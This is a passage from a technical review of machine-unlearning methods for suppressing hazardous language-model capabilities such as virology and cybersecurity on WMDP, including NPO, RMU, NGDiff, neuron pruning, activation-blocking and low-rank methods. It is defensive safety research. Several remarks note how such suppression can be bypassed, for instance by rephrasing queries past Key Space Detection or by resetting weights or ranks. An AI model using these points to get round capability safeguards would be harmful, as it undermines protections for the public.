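Differentiating shows what the change does. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent update for each text by

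$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so the two methods take the same first step. As a text becomes less probable, $w$ falls towards zero. In a joint run, this automatically shifts training from the target whose texts have dropped more in probability to the one whose texts have dropped less.

The shift can be misdirected, though, because the ratio it depends on varies with text length. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and every word in the forget texts has become half as probable. For a text of 20 words, $r = 2^{-20}$ and the weight is 0.4. For a text of 100 words, $r = 2^{-100}$ and the weight is 0.002. If the virology set consists of long extracts and the cybersecurity set of short ones, NPO will almost stop training on virology while still training strongly on cybersecurity, even though the model has forgotten both equally per word. Cutting all passages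 to the same length removes this particular imbalance.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP test, leaves output probabilities alone and works on activations at one layer of the network:

$$L_k^{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \in F_k}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} \left\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \right\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations at word $t$, $|y|$ is the number of words, $u$ is a random vector of length one, fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets how far along $u$ the activations should go. The aim is to make the activations useless to the later layers. Li and colleagues compute the forget and retain losses at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it. The displaced copy of the original activations, described earlier, belongs to the first version of the method,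 which they called CUT.

RMU's loss is zero when the activations reach $c\,u$, and its gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so a target whose activations are already close to $c\,u$ contributes little to the update. If $c$ is much larger than the length of ordinary activations, the squared distance starts near $c^2$ for every target, so their initial losses tend to be similar. But RMU works poorly if $c$ is smaller than the length of the existing activations, as it can be in later layers, and a value of $c$ that suits one target's text may not suit another's.

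### Balancing the targets by the length of their gradients

A developer can correct an imbalance by hand, giving each forget loss its own factor and repeating the run until the scores come out even. With three targets and a retain loss there are already three ratios to search over. Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, automate the choice for one forget set and one retain set. Their method, NGDiff (normalised gradient difference), divides each gradient by its length before combining them:

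$$d = \frac{g_R}{\lVert g_R \rVert} - \frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F \rVert}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, d,$$

where $g_R$ and $g_F$ are the gradients of the retain loss and of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A forget gradient a hundred times longer than the retain gradient can no longer drown it out.

Normalising the gradients also guarantees that a small enough step lowers the loss on retained text and raises it on the forget set, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. If $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between them, then $g_R \cdot d = \lVert g_R \rVert (1 - \cos)$, which is never negative, and $g_F \cdot d = -\lVert g_F \rVert (1 - \cos)$, which is never positive. To choose the step size, Jin and colleagues measure the retain loss at the current weights and at one point on either side along $d$, fit a parabola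 through the three values, and move to its lowest point. They repeat this every ten steps.

They tested the method on facts about invented authors and on BBC news articles. In the invented-authors test, they report 40% higher performance on retained material with Llama-2-7B, at a comparable level of forgetting. Each test has only one target, and neither target is an ability such as hacking.

The obvious extension to several targets is to normalise every forget gradient separately, so that no target dominates through size alone. The guarantee does not carry over. Write $r$ for the retain gradient and $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the two forget gradients, all scaled to length one, and let the update be

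$$d = r - a\,(f_1 + f_2).$$

Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are orthogonal and each has a cosine of 0.6 with $r$. Then $r \cdot d = 1 - 1.2a$, which must be positive to protect the retained text, and $f_1 \cdot d = f_2 \cdot d = 0.6 - a$, which must be negative to suppress the targets.

| Value of $a$ | $r \cdot d$ | $f_1 \cdot d$ and $f_2 \cdot d$ | Effect of a small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (average the forget gradients) | +0.40 | +0.10 | Retained text improves, but so do both targets |
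| 0.7 | +0.16 | −0.10 | Retained text improves, both targets get worse |
| 1 (add the forget gradients) | −0.20 | −0.40 | Both targets get worse, but so does retained text |

Averaging and adding are the natural choices, but both fail in this example. A value between 0.6 and 0.83 works, but the developer would have to compute it from the angles, and for some sets of gradients no weighting satisfies every condition. If all the cosines are close to zero, averaging and adding both work, and the extension then takes little compute to stop one target from dominating.

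Normalising has a second drawback in a joint run. NPO and RMU reduce the gradient of a target that has already been suppressed, but dividing the gradient by its length scales it back up to length one. A suppressed target would then affect the update as much as one that still needs training. Normalisation therefore needs a rule that drops each target once its test score is low enough.

Jin and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, any fixed weighting leads to a model that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on the other. They point out that this is a weak guarantee, since a model that retains everything can qualify. By the same reasoning, when there are several targets, a model that has lost all of its virology capability but kept all of its cybersecurity capability can also qualify.

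### The 2024 experiment on biology and cybersecurity

Li and colleagues applied four methods to Zephyr-7B, each time targeting biology and cybersecurity together. LLMU builds on gradient ascent. SCRUB alternates between pushing the model's predictions away from the original's on the forget sets and pushing them toward the original's on the retain set. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget sets than for the retain set. CUT is the forerunner of RMU. The table gives accuracy in percent from the first version of the paper.

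| Method | Biology (target) | Cybersecurity (target) | Chemistry (not a target) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 42.9 | 44.2 | 58.5 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 39.3 | 45.2 |
| SCRUB | 43.4 | 37.3 | 39.6 | 51.9 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 35.9 | 41.5 |
| CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 40.5 | 57.0 |

CUT worked far better than the other methods. It reduced cybersecurity accuracy to chance and biology accuracy close to it, while MMLU fell by 1.5 points. LLMU lowered MMLU by 13 points and barely reduced biology accuracy. One reason for SCRUB's weak result may be that it does badly without most of the training data relevant to the target, and Li and colleagues didn't have that data.

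The methods suppressed the two targets unequally. Normalised suppression under SCRUB was 0.55 for biology and 0.31 for cybersecurity, while under SSD it was 0.25 for biology and 0.50 for cybersecurity. The forget sets were the same, so neither subject was harder to suppress under both methods, and a developer who found the right balance for one method would have had to find it again for the other. CUT was more even, at 0.89 for biology and 1.01 for cybersecurity, but it also shows the problem of a shared stopping point. Cybersecurity was already at chance, so further training to remove the last four points on biology would also have kept changing how the model handled cybersecurity text, without any useful further suppression.

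Among subjects near the targets, CUT damaged specialist knowledge much more than general knowledge. It lowered MMLU virology from 52.4% to 22.9% and computer security from 63% to 50%, but college biology only from 65.3% to 64.6% and college computer science from 50% to 47%. SCRUB did nearly the opposite, with computer security losing one point and college biology losing twelve. The MMLU average can therefore fall by only 1.5 points even when the model loses a whole subject.

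Li and colleagues later revised both the test and the method. With the shorter question set and RMU, they report these scores before and after joint suppression:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Normalised suppression lies between 0.79 and 0.89 in all six cases, and the two targets in each model differ by at most 0.05. All three models are old and small by current standards, but the pattern held in both Zephyr-7B and the two much larger models.

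Every method in the first version lowered the chemistry score, but for three of them general damage is a simpler explanation than spillover from the two targets. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD removed 26%, 24% and 43% of the chemistry score above chance, and 40%, 20% and 51% of the MMLU score above chance, so chemistry fell less than MMLU or only slightly more. CUT removed 19% for chemistry and only 4% for MMLU, so its effect on chemistry might be specific, but the 3.7-point fall is within the margin of error for a single chemistry score. In the revised experiment, RMU left Zephyr's chemistry score unchanged at 45.8%. The evidence that a precise method spills over into chemistry is therefore weak, and a developer who also wants to suppress chemistry probably needs a separate forget set for it.

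None of these results measures the interference between biology and cybersecurity, because every row is a joint run. Measuring it would take two more runs per method, one on each target alone. For three MMLU subjects, the single-target runs exist and only the joint run is missing. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove physics, law and economics from Zephyr-7B in three separate runs, which lowered the full MMLU score by 1.5, 4.1 and 3.6 points respectively. If the losses were additive, removing all three subjects from one model would lower the score by 9.2 points. Part of that loss is intended, since the full score includes the removed subjects.

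### Later results on the same test

Later papers often list scores for two or three parts of WMDP side by side, and those scores can come from one model or several. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) reports biology, cybersecurity and chemistry scores for three models and four methods. It treats each part as a separate unlearning target, so each score shows the effect of unlearning that ability alone. Gradient ascent on the whole of Qwen3-8B lowers the scores from 64.8%, 61.7% and 59.9% to 38.9%, 40.8% and 39.6%, but this doesn't show that a single model lost most of all three abilities.

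The same caution applies to their figures for general performance. Averaged over several benchmarks, gradient ascent kept 87.4% of the original model's performance and gradient difference kept 91.2%. If a single model had to lose all three abilities and the performance losses added up, gradient ascent would reduce general performance by almost 38% and gradient difference by about 26%. Single-target runs can't show whether the true loss would be lower, because the three runs damage the same things, or higher, because curvature makes the combination worse.

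Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, test eight methods on StableLM Zephyr 3B, including gradient ascent, NPO and their own, which pushes hardest where the model is uncertain about the next word. Each row of results has a biology score, a cybersecurity score and one MMLU score. These scores could come from a model trained against both targets or from a model trained against one and tested on both, so they may not be evidence about joint suppression.

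| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 35.8 | 45.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
| NPO | 37.3 | 30.1 | 35.3 |
| Method of Koh and colleagues | 36.5 | 29.8 | 35.2 |

The methods were hardly selective on either reading. Gradient ascent removed 47% of the model's above-chance score on biology, 56% on cybersecurity and 49% on MMLU, so the model lost general knowledge about as fast as it lost the targets. The method of Koh and colleagues did somewhat better on biology, removing 59%, with the same damage to MMLU. They chose settings that left every model near 35% on MMLU to compare forgetting at the same level of general knowledge, and gentler settings would have done less harm. The MMLU loss is still much larger than RMU's one or two points, although the model is smaller and weaker than those of Li and colleagues, and its cybersecurity score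 started only 11 points above chance.

Of these three studies, only the 2024 experiment clearly suppressed more than one WMDP domain in the same model.

### Joint effects inferred from separate removals

Zhao and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn 48 training datasets, one per model, and tested the resulting models on 31 benchmarks. The datasets included books, Wikipedia, 15 programming languages and 17 kinds of algorithm problem. They also report what they call the joint impact of several datasets, but they never removed datasets together. They calculated it for each pair of datasets by correlating how the two separate removals changed 19 abilities.

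Removing papers on economics, quantitative finance or statistics caused nearly the same pattern of damage, with correlations above 0.95. The correlation between the effects of removing Wikipedia and removing scientific preprints was −0.07, which Zhao and colleagues read as independent contributions. For Wikipedia and the less popular StackExchange questions, the correlation was −0.58, because each removal hurt several abilities but seldom the same ones.

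To first order, the pattern of damage from removing two datasets together is the sum of the patterns from removing each one alone. A developer could then expect highly correlated removals to concentrate their damage on a few abilities, and negatively correlated ones to spread it over many. But the correlation doesn't measure the amount of damage, because it compares each change with that removal's average change. Two removals that both harm all 19 abilities can still be negatively correlated. The developer also can't tell from the correlation whether removing one dataset makes another easier or harder to remove.

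The same study gives a more direct view of how suppression spreads between subjects. After the model had unlearned the mathematics articles in Wikipedia, Zhao and colleagues measured its perplexity on other parts of the encyclopedia:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (target) | 5.60 | 28.14 |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 |
| Biology | 5.66 | 6.97 |
| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 |
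| Psychology | 6.15 | 7.05 |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 |
| Law | 4.69 | 5.08 |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 |

Zhao and colleagues describe psychology, history, law and linguistics as unaffected, but perplexity rose by 15% in psychology and 12% in history, despite the pauses for retraining. Physics rose much more. Measured in loss, the logarithm of perplexity, the increase in physics was about 41% of the increase in mathematics, and the increase in chemistry was 22%. This spillover would help considerably if a developer wanted to suppress both mathematics and physics, but it would be a problem if they wanted to keep physics. The spillover in accuracy at solving problems could be smaller, though, because these figures measure perplexity on encyclopedia articles.

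## Confining the change to a small part of the network

Most of the joint methods above can change any weight in the network. A developer can instead look for the few parts that a target capability depends on and change only those. If different capabilities depend on different parts, the developer should be able to suppress several of them with little overlap between the changes.

Suppose virology depends on 2% of a model's neurons and cybersecurity also depends on 2%. If the two sets were unrelated, only 0.04% of the neurons would belong to both, and suppressing both abilities would remove just under 4%. The same reasoning applies to directions in a weight matrix. A rank-one adapter, the smallest kind, adds the product of a single column and a single row. In a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, two such additions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 1/2,048, so many edits can be made with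 very little overlap.

Real abilities may not divide so neatly, since virology and chemistry probably share more than two random selections would. Edits in separate places can also interact, because each layer works on the output of earlier layers. In the second-order expansion of the loss, the cross term between two edits can be large even when they share no weights.

### Removing neurons

Nearly all current language models alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. The outputs of that function are the activations of the layer's *neurons*.

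*Selective pruning* removes the neurons that are more active on the target than on other text. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each neuron $n$ by a ratio:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}, \qquad I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|.$$

Here $z_n(d)$ is the neuron's activation on word $d$, so $I$ is its average size on a dataset, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program removes the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores by setting their weights to zero. It then recomputes all the scores, because other neurons may compensate for the removed ones, and removes another 2%. It repeats this until the developer decides to stop.

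A ratio can be misleading when both activations are small. A neuron that averages 0.02 on code and 0.001 on general text scores nearly 20 if $\epsilon$ is negligible. One that averages 5 on code and 1 on general text scores only 5, although it probably matters far more to the model's programming ability.

The main experiment was an attempt to remove a model's ability to predict computer code while keeping its ability to predict general text. When an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights had lost 5% of its accuracy on general text, it had lost about 35% on code. When its loss on code reached about 80%, it had lost 20% on general text, which is too much for most uses.

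Performance on code was easier to separate from performance on general text in some models than in others. For four smaller models, the table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, that Pochinkov and Schoots found between the fall in accuracy on code and the fall on general text. Dropout switches off a random share of activations at each training step.

| Model | Trained with dropout | Removing feed-forward neurons | Removing attention neurons |
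|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

The gap from removing feed-forward neurons was smallest in Pythia, the only model trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the reverse, because dropout should encourage a network to store the same information in several places. They now suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. But the four models also differ in training data and design, so this explanation is a guess based on very few cases. A developer who controls pretraining can try to separate abilities more directly by building a removable module for each one, as Anthropic has done.

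Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Removing offensive cybersecurity while keeping ordinary programming is likely to be more like separating Python from other languages.

Pruning can also cause sudden damage. To reduce toxic output in Llama-2-7B, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons, and MMLU fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After two steps of that size, the score could drop to 0% and perplexity could exceed 100,000. They suspect that the later step removed a few critical neurons with very large activations. They removed one ability at a time, but the same damage could occur when suppressing two together. Removing 0.5% of the neurons for each ability could look harmless when tested separately, while removing both sets, nearly 1% in total, could destroy the model.

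### Changing or blocking activations

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) used selective pruning as a baseline and found a more severe failure. They tried to make four models, with 2 to 70 billion weights, lose either mathematics or Python programming while keeping the other. They tested mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and programming with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Pruning worked when the target was mathematics, but when the target was programming, the pruned model produced nonsense even after losing only 0.01% of its neurons. In Llama-3-8B, that would be 46 of about 459,000 feed-forward neurons.

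Li, Sun and Weng suggest that programming and mathematics share neurons. In a smaller model, they had found neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords but also to numbers. Shared neurons alone would not explain why the model could no longer produce sensible text. Damage to a few critical neurons, like those suspected in Llama-2-7B, would explain it better. The retain set may have added to the problem, because a neuron that is essential for ordinary language but mostly inactive during word problems gets a high score when mathematics is the only ability to keep.

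Their first alternative, *Neuron Adjust*, leaves every neuron in place and changes its value while the model is running. The developer runs the model on both datasets and records each neuron's value before the nonlinear function. A normal distribution with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ describes the values on the forget set, and one with $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ describes those on the retain set. When the model later produces a value $v$, the program computes its probability density under each distribution, $p_f$ and $p_r$. If $p_r$ is at least as large, the value stays. Otherwise, with probability $p_f/(p_f + p_r)$, the program replaces it with

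$$v_{\text{new}} = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

Suppose a neuron has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 on programming tasks, and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 on mathematics. A value of 4 is then one standard deviation above the programming mean, and the program almost certainly replaces it with −0.5, one standard deviation below the mathematics mean. The program puts the new value on the opposite side of the mean as an extra penalty. In the mathematics and programming experiments, it adjusted at most 3% of the neurons, those with the largest differences between the two means.

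Neuron Adjust treats each neuron separately, so it may change how the model processes a question about history because one neuron happens to take a value typical of programming. It is also designed to suppress a single capability. If mathematics must be suppressed along with programming, replacing a value typical of programming with one typical of mathematics does not help.

Li, Sun and Weng also suppressed one language at a time in Llama-3-8B and measured its reading comprehension in all seven languages, which gives a grid like the one described earlier. Neuron Adjust suppressed English, Spanish and Hindi without much harm to the others. When the target was German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, comprehension of at least one other language also fell a great deal. The researchers did not suppress two languages together.

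*Key Space Detection* considers the neurons together. Li, Sun and Weng noticed that questions calling for the same skill produce similar lists of activations in a feed-forward layer. They compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every activation over the forget set, then draw a box that extends $a\sigma$ from the mean in each direction. If all the activations lie inside the box while the model is running, the program stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid."

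A larger box contains more of the targeted questions but can also include unrelated ones. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of 15 standard deviations around the average GSM8K question contained nearly all the mathematics questions and no programming questions. A few programming questions fell inside the box only when it was larger than 20 standard deviations.

Using this method to suppress mathematics and programming together in Llama-3-70B reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 47.5% to 8.1% and on MBPP from 61.1% to 0.5%, while MMLU went from 64.9% to 64.8%. Guessing scores about zero on both GSM8K and MBPP, so the normalised suppression was 0.83 for mathematics and 0.99 for programming.

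These are among the best joint results for any method, but much of the success comes from the method's design. Each target has its own box, and the program blocks any question that falls into either. If the boxes are the same size as in the single runs, adding a second box can't unblock anything, so it can't weaken the suppression of the first target. Together, the two boxes can't block more retained questions than the sum of what each blocks separately. The design therefore guarantees that interference between targets and excess collateral loss are zero or negative, which changes to the weights don't guarantee.

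The MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points, or about 14 questions, although the benchmark has at least 100 questions on elementary mathematics alone. The program must have let most of those through. The boxes seem to detect questions that look like the ones in GSM8K, rather than mathematics in general, so a user might get past the program by presenting a problem in another format.

Key Space Detection also only hides abilities, like an output filter that reads activations instead of text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the check.

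### A few directions in every layer

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) argue that an ability rarely belongs to particular neurons or layers, because a neuron may serve several abilities and an ability may depend on many layers. They therefore look for a few directions in every weight matrix by training a low-rank adapter to make the model worse at one task.

Each training example has a prompt $x$, a right answer $y^+$ and a wrong answer $y^-$. For a request to translate "hello" into French, these might be "bonjour" and "adios". The loss on the target is the gap between their log-probabilities:

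$$L_{\text{target}} = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x).$$

For judgments about whole sentences, such as which of two is grammatical, the average log-probability per word replaces that of a single answer.

Fu and colleagues want to reduce the gap to zero, so that the model can't tell the answers apart. But the loss as written has no minimum at zero, so training would keep lowering the loss until the model firmly preferred the wrong answer. Their examples show some of this overshoot. In one, the model must work out that Diego gave the gift to Estelle and not to Diego. Estelle's probability began 0.312 above Diego's and ended 0.224 below it. If the loss used the absolute value or square of the gap, training would stop at equality.

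Three further terms limit the damage. The most important one penalises whatever the adapter contributes on general text:

$$L_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \left\lVert \gamma\, B_l A_l\, h_l(x) \right\rVert^2\right],$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the input to adapted layer $l$, $N$ is the number of such layers, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The penalty is zero if the adapter adds nothing when the model reads general text. A second term penalises the average square of the adapter's entries, which keeps them from growing without limit. The last term penalises their average absolute value, which drives many of them towards zero and concentrates the change in fewer places. Fu and colleagues found that leaving out any of the three made suppression weaker and harmed other abilities more.

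The adapter has rank 2, so $B$ has two columns and $A$ has two rows for each weight matrix. In Llama-3.2-1B, adapters of this size on all the attention and feed-forward matrices hold about 1.4 million numbers, or 0.1% of the model. Despite this small size, the product $BA$ can alter every entry of every matrix, so the change isn't confined to one place.

Fu and colleagues compared their method, *SCALPEL*, with eight others that find the parts of the model most important for a task and add noise to them. Each method could change only ten components. Across five tasks, *SCALPEL* lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 points, more than any other method, and kept perplexity on general text within 0.1 of its original 11.1. On the task of identifying who received a gift, the best of the other methods lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104.

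Fu and colleagues also tried ranks of 1, 4 and 8, and take the results as evidence that abilities occupy only a few directions. Rank 2 lowered accuracy on common sense by 21 points, while the other ranks each lowered it by only 3. But a larger adapter can do anything a smaller one can, so a larger adapter's worse result must come from the training or from noise. The scale $\gamma$ is 16 divided by the rank. If they kept that rule, the scale at rank 8 was a quarter of the scale at rank 2, which would make the larger adapter change the model more slowly.

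### Twenty-four abilities, removed one at a time

In their largest experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a separate adapter to suppress each of 24 abilities of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. No model lost more than one ability. Overall capability is the model's average score on about 50 new questions for each of the 24 abilities, with the model writing its own answers. The original model scored 49.7% and had a perplexity of 11.12. The table shows some of the strongest and weakest cases.

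| Target | Accuracy on the target (%) | Perplexity afterwards | Overall capability afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0 → 0.0 | 11.11 | 51.6 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4 → 19.4 | 11.21 | 48.0 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9 → 51.5 | 11.29 | 46.0 |
| Common sense | 94.9 → 56.4 | 12.42 | 37.9 |
| Dialogue | 82.5 → 0.0 | 13.56 | 41.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 → 24.1 | 17.18 | 42.6 |
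| Memory and context | 75.0 → 41.7 | 18.01 | 42.2 |
| Language generation | 100.0 → 77.8 | 50.60 | 41.5 |
| Language understanding | 100.0 → 96.7 | 13.55 | 47.7 |
| Analogies | 79.5 → 75.0 | 11.41 | 50.7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5 → 75.0 | 11.04 | 51.9 |

On average, accuracy on the target fell from 67.5% to 41.6%, perplexity rose by 2.8 to 13.90, and overall capability fell by 2.5 points. More than half of the average rise in perplexity comes from the language generation case. Without that case, the average rise would be 1.2.

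Language generation is the clearest failure. The adapter lowered the target score by only 22 points but raised perplexity from 11.12 to 50.60. Fu and colleagues explain that abilities like this rely on mechanisms the model uses for everything. Reading comprehension and memory fit the same explanation, since the model needs both to predict ordinary text.

The differences at the bottom of the table mean little because each test has only a few dozen questions. The rise in spatial reasoning and the fall in language understanding each amount to about one question. The method seems to have had no real effect on these abilities, and Fu and colleagues offer no way to predict which abilities it will fail to suppress.

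Some of the successes may be shallower than they look. In the main experiments, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so chance is 50%. Logical reasoning and common sense ended near that level, as they would if the model chose at random. If the larger experiment used the same measure, a model that scores 0% in mathematics gives the wrong answer a higher probability every time, and its normalised suppression is 2.0. To do that, some part of the model must still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But six of the 24 scores were already below 50% before any suppression, so the questions may be flawed or the measure may be different.

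The fall in moral reasoning could have an even simpler explanation. The answer to each question is "yes" or "no", and it is "yes" for four of the five questions that Fu and colleagues print. If the rest are similar, an adapter could produce most of the fall just by making "no" more likely.

The overall score after mathematics was suppressed supports the same conclusion. This score must include the suppressed ability, because its starting value is the same whichever of the 24 abilities is targeted. If the model had stopped giving correct mathematical answers in its own words, the average would have fallen by up to four points. It rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error of about 3 points for 1,200 questions. Either the model could barely answer the mathematics questions before suppression, or suppression taught it to misjudge pairs of answers without removing much of its mathematical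 ability.

The loss in overall capability appears to depend heavily on which abilities a developer removes. If the losses were additive, removing mathematics, moral reasoning and logic from one model would lower overall capability by 3.5 points. Removing common sense, dialogue and reading comprehension would lower it by 27.3 points, more than half the original score. These figures are sums of the losses from removing each ability separately, and nobody in this study suppressed two abilities together to check them.

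### Similar adapters for related abilities

To see whether related abilities use the same directions, Fu and colleagues computed the correlation between all the numbers in each pair of adapters. On a map that places similar adapters close together, the language abilities formed one group and the reasoning abilities another. The adapters for 67 points of English grammar also grouped by type, such as syntax or word forms.

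Adapters for basic language tasks made their largest changes in early to middle layers, those for complex reasoning in middle to late layers, and those for creative tasks in even later layers.

If two adapters change the weights in similar directions, the earlier account of gradients and curvature predicts that suppressing one target will help suppress the other, but also that the risk of excess collateral loss will be higher. Adapters that barely overlap would be easier to add together, which is one way to combine edits made separately.

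This measurement is indirect, however, because only the product $BA$ affects the model, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ changes the list but not the model. Two adapters with the same effect could therefore have a low correlation. Two adapters could also have a high correlation merely because their training started from the same random numbers. Comparing the products would avoid this problem, and testing each adapter on all 24 abilities would measure spillover directly.

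### A rank setting for every matrix

*No More, No Less* (2026) applies the computer security principle that each user or request should have only the access it needs. The method lets the developer switch off part of each matrix instead of adding a small change to the model. The resulting models are called Nested Least-Privilege Networks.

The first step replaces a weight matrix $W$ with a product $BA$ that is nearly equal to it. This $B$ has as many columns as $W$ can have independent directions, 896 for the matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The developer then chooses a rank $g$, and the model uses only the first $g$ columns of $B$ and the first $g$ rows of $A$:

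$$W_g = B_{:,\,1:g}\; A_{1:g,\,:}.$$

At $g = 896$ the whole matrix is active, and at $g = 44$ only about 5% of its components are. The settings are nested, meaning that any component active at one rank is also active at every higher rank.

Cutting the rank of an ordinary model this way ruins its performance, because it was trained only at full rank. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the factorised model on about a billion words and word pieces of general text. Each training step used two losses, one at full rank and one at a random lower rank. After this fine-tuning, perplexity rose only gently as the rank fell, except at the lowest ranks.

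Each matrix can have its own rank, and the developer can change those ranks for every request. One stored model could therefore offer several capability profiles. But this only works while the developer controls the settings, because anyone who downloads the weights can set every rank back to its maximum.

The researchers searched for useful settings by lowering the rank of one feed-forward matrix at a time and testing the model on five MMLU subjects: biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most changes had no measurable effect, but a few reduced performance on particular subjects. The strongest effects usually came from changing the last matrix in a feed-forward layer.

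They then searched for combinations of settings. The search started with up to 20 matrices whose single changes had lowered the targets by at least one point on average and the other subjects by no more than one. It added one matrix at a time, kept the eight best combinations after each round, and stopped at nine matrices. A final stage adjusted the ranks. The score to maximise was

$$\bar a_{\text{keep}} - 2\,\bar a_{\text{target}} - 100 \sum_{t} \max(0,\; \Delta_t - 0.01),$$

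where $\bar a$ is average accuracy, written as a fraction, and $\Delta_t$ is the fall in accuracy on subject $t$ among those to keep. The last term makes any fall above one point extremely costly. If a single subject falls by two points, the penalty cancels the gain from lowering the average target score by 50 points.

### One target compared with two

*No More, No Less* describes two searches on Qwen2.5-0.5B, one to suppress chemistry alone and one to suppress chemistry and biology together. Each search found a combination of matrices that lowered performance on the target subjects and preserved it on the others. The paper gives the size of these changes only in charts. It also reports that many different combinations could suppress the same subject, so the abilities don't seem to depend on a single set of matrices.

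The second search is a real case of joint suppression, but its aim differed from the first's. The first search targeted only chemistry and had to preserve biology and three other subjects, so the penalty ruled out almost any combination that lowered biology by more than a point. The second search targeted both chemistry and biology, so lowering biology counted as success and only the other three subjects needed protection. Suppressing two related abilities can therefore be easier for this search than suppressing one and keeping the other.

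The score also depends on the average of the targets, so lowering biology by 20 points and leaving chemistry alone counts as much as lowering each by 10. A developer who needs both to fall would have to score the worse of the two results or set a limit for each.

Any difference in chemistry accuracy between the two models would also be hard to attribute to interference between targets, because the searches could produce different choices of matrices and ranks. Measuring excess collateral loss would require a third search targeting only biology.

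The researchers write that suppression came with "no degradation in other performance metrics", but those metrics cover at most four subjects, all in science, mathematics or computing. They report no tests of law, history, writing or conversation for the chosen combinations. Their phrase elsewhere in the paper, "limited collateral damage", fits the evidence better.

Even for the subjects tested, the absence of damage is not an independent finding, because the search required it. The search could try about 2,000 combinations before the final adjustments, and it kept those with the best scores, some of which may have been good by chance. On 300 questions with an accuracy near 40%, the 95% interval is about ±5.5 points, much wider than the one-point limit. Comparing results question by question may narrow that interval, but the search still favours settings that happened to do well on these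 particular questions. The description of the search mentions no separate set of questions for the final result. Testing the winning combinations on new questions, in many more subjects, would show how much of the selectivity is real.

Another limitation is the model's small size. Qwen2.5-0.5B has half a billion weights, and models that small often score only slightly above chance on difficult subjects, so a modest drop in accuracy can amount to full suppression. The search also requires accuracy scores for thousands of versions of the model, which takes a lot of computation for larger models.

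### What a probe found at low rank

*No More, No Less* also tested whether lowering the rank removes information or only stops the model from expressing it. Pythia-1B, a model with one billion weights, was trained to judge whether the brackets in a sequence match, then told to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead. For each rank, a simple classifier called a *probe* was trained to read the correct answer from the activations in the model's last layer.

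At ranks of 512 and above, the model followed the instruction and its accuracy fell almost to chance. The probe still recovered the answer nearly as well as the model had without the instruction, so the instruction had hidden the ability, as refusal training does. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe's accuracy also fell almost to chance, and so did the model's accuracy under an ordinary prompt.

This is good evidence that a very low rank stops the model from working out the answer in a form that a simple classifier can read. It doesn't rule out traces in earlier layers or in a more complicated form, and it doesn't show that the loss was selective. The ranks had to be very low, since with 128 of 2,048 components the model could still judge the brackets with 87% accuracy. The researchers didn't report a similar probe for the combinations that suppressed chemistry and biology. Those combinations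 changed at most nine matrices and left the rest at full rank, so a probe might still find chemistry knowledge there.

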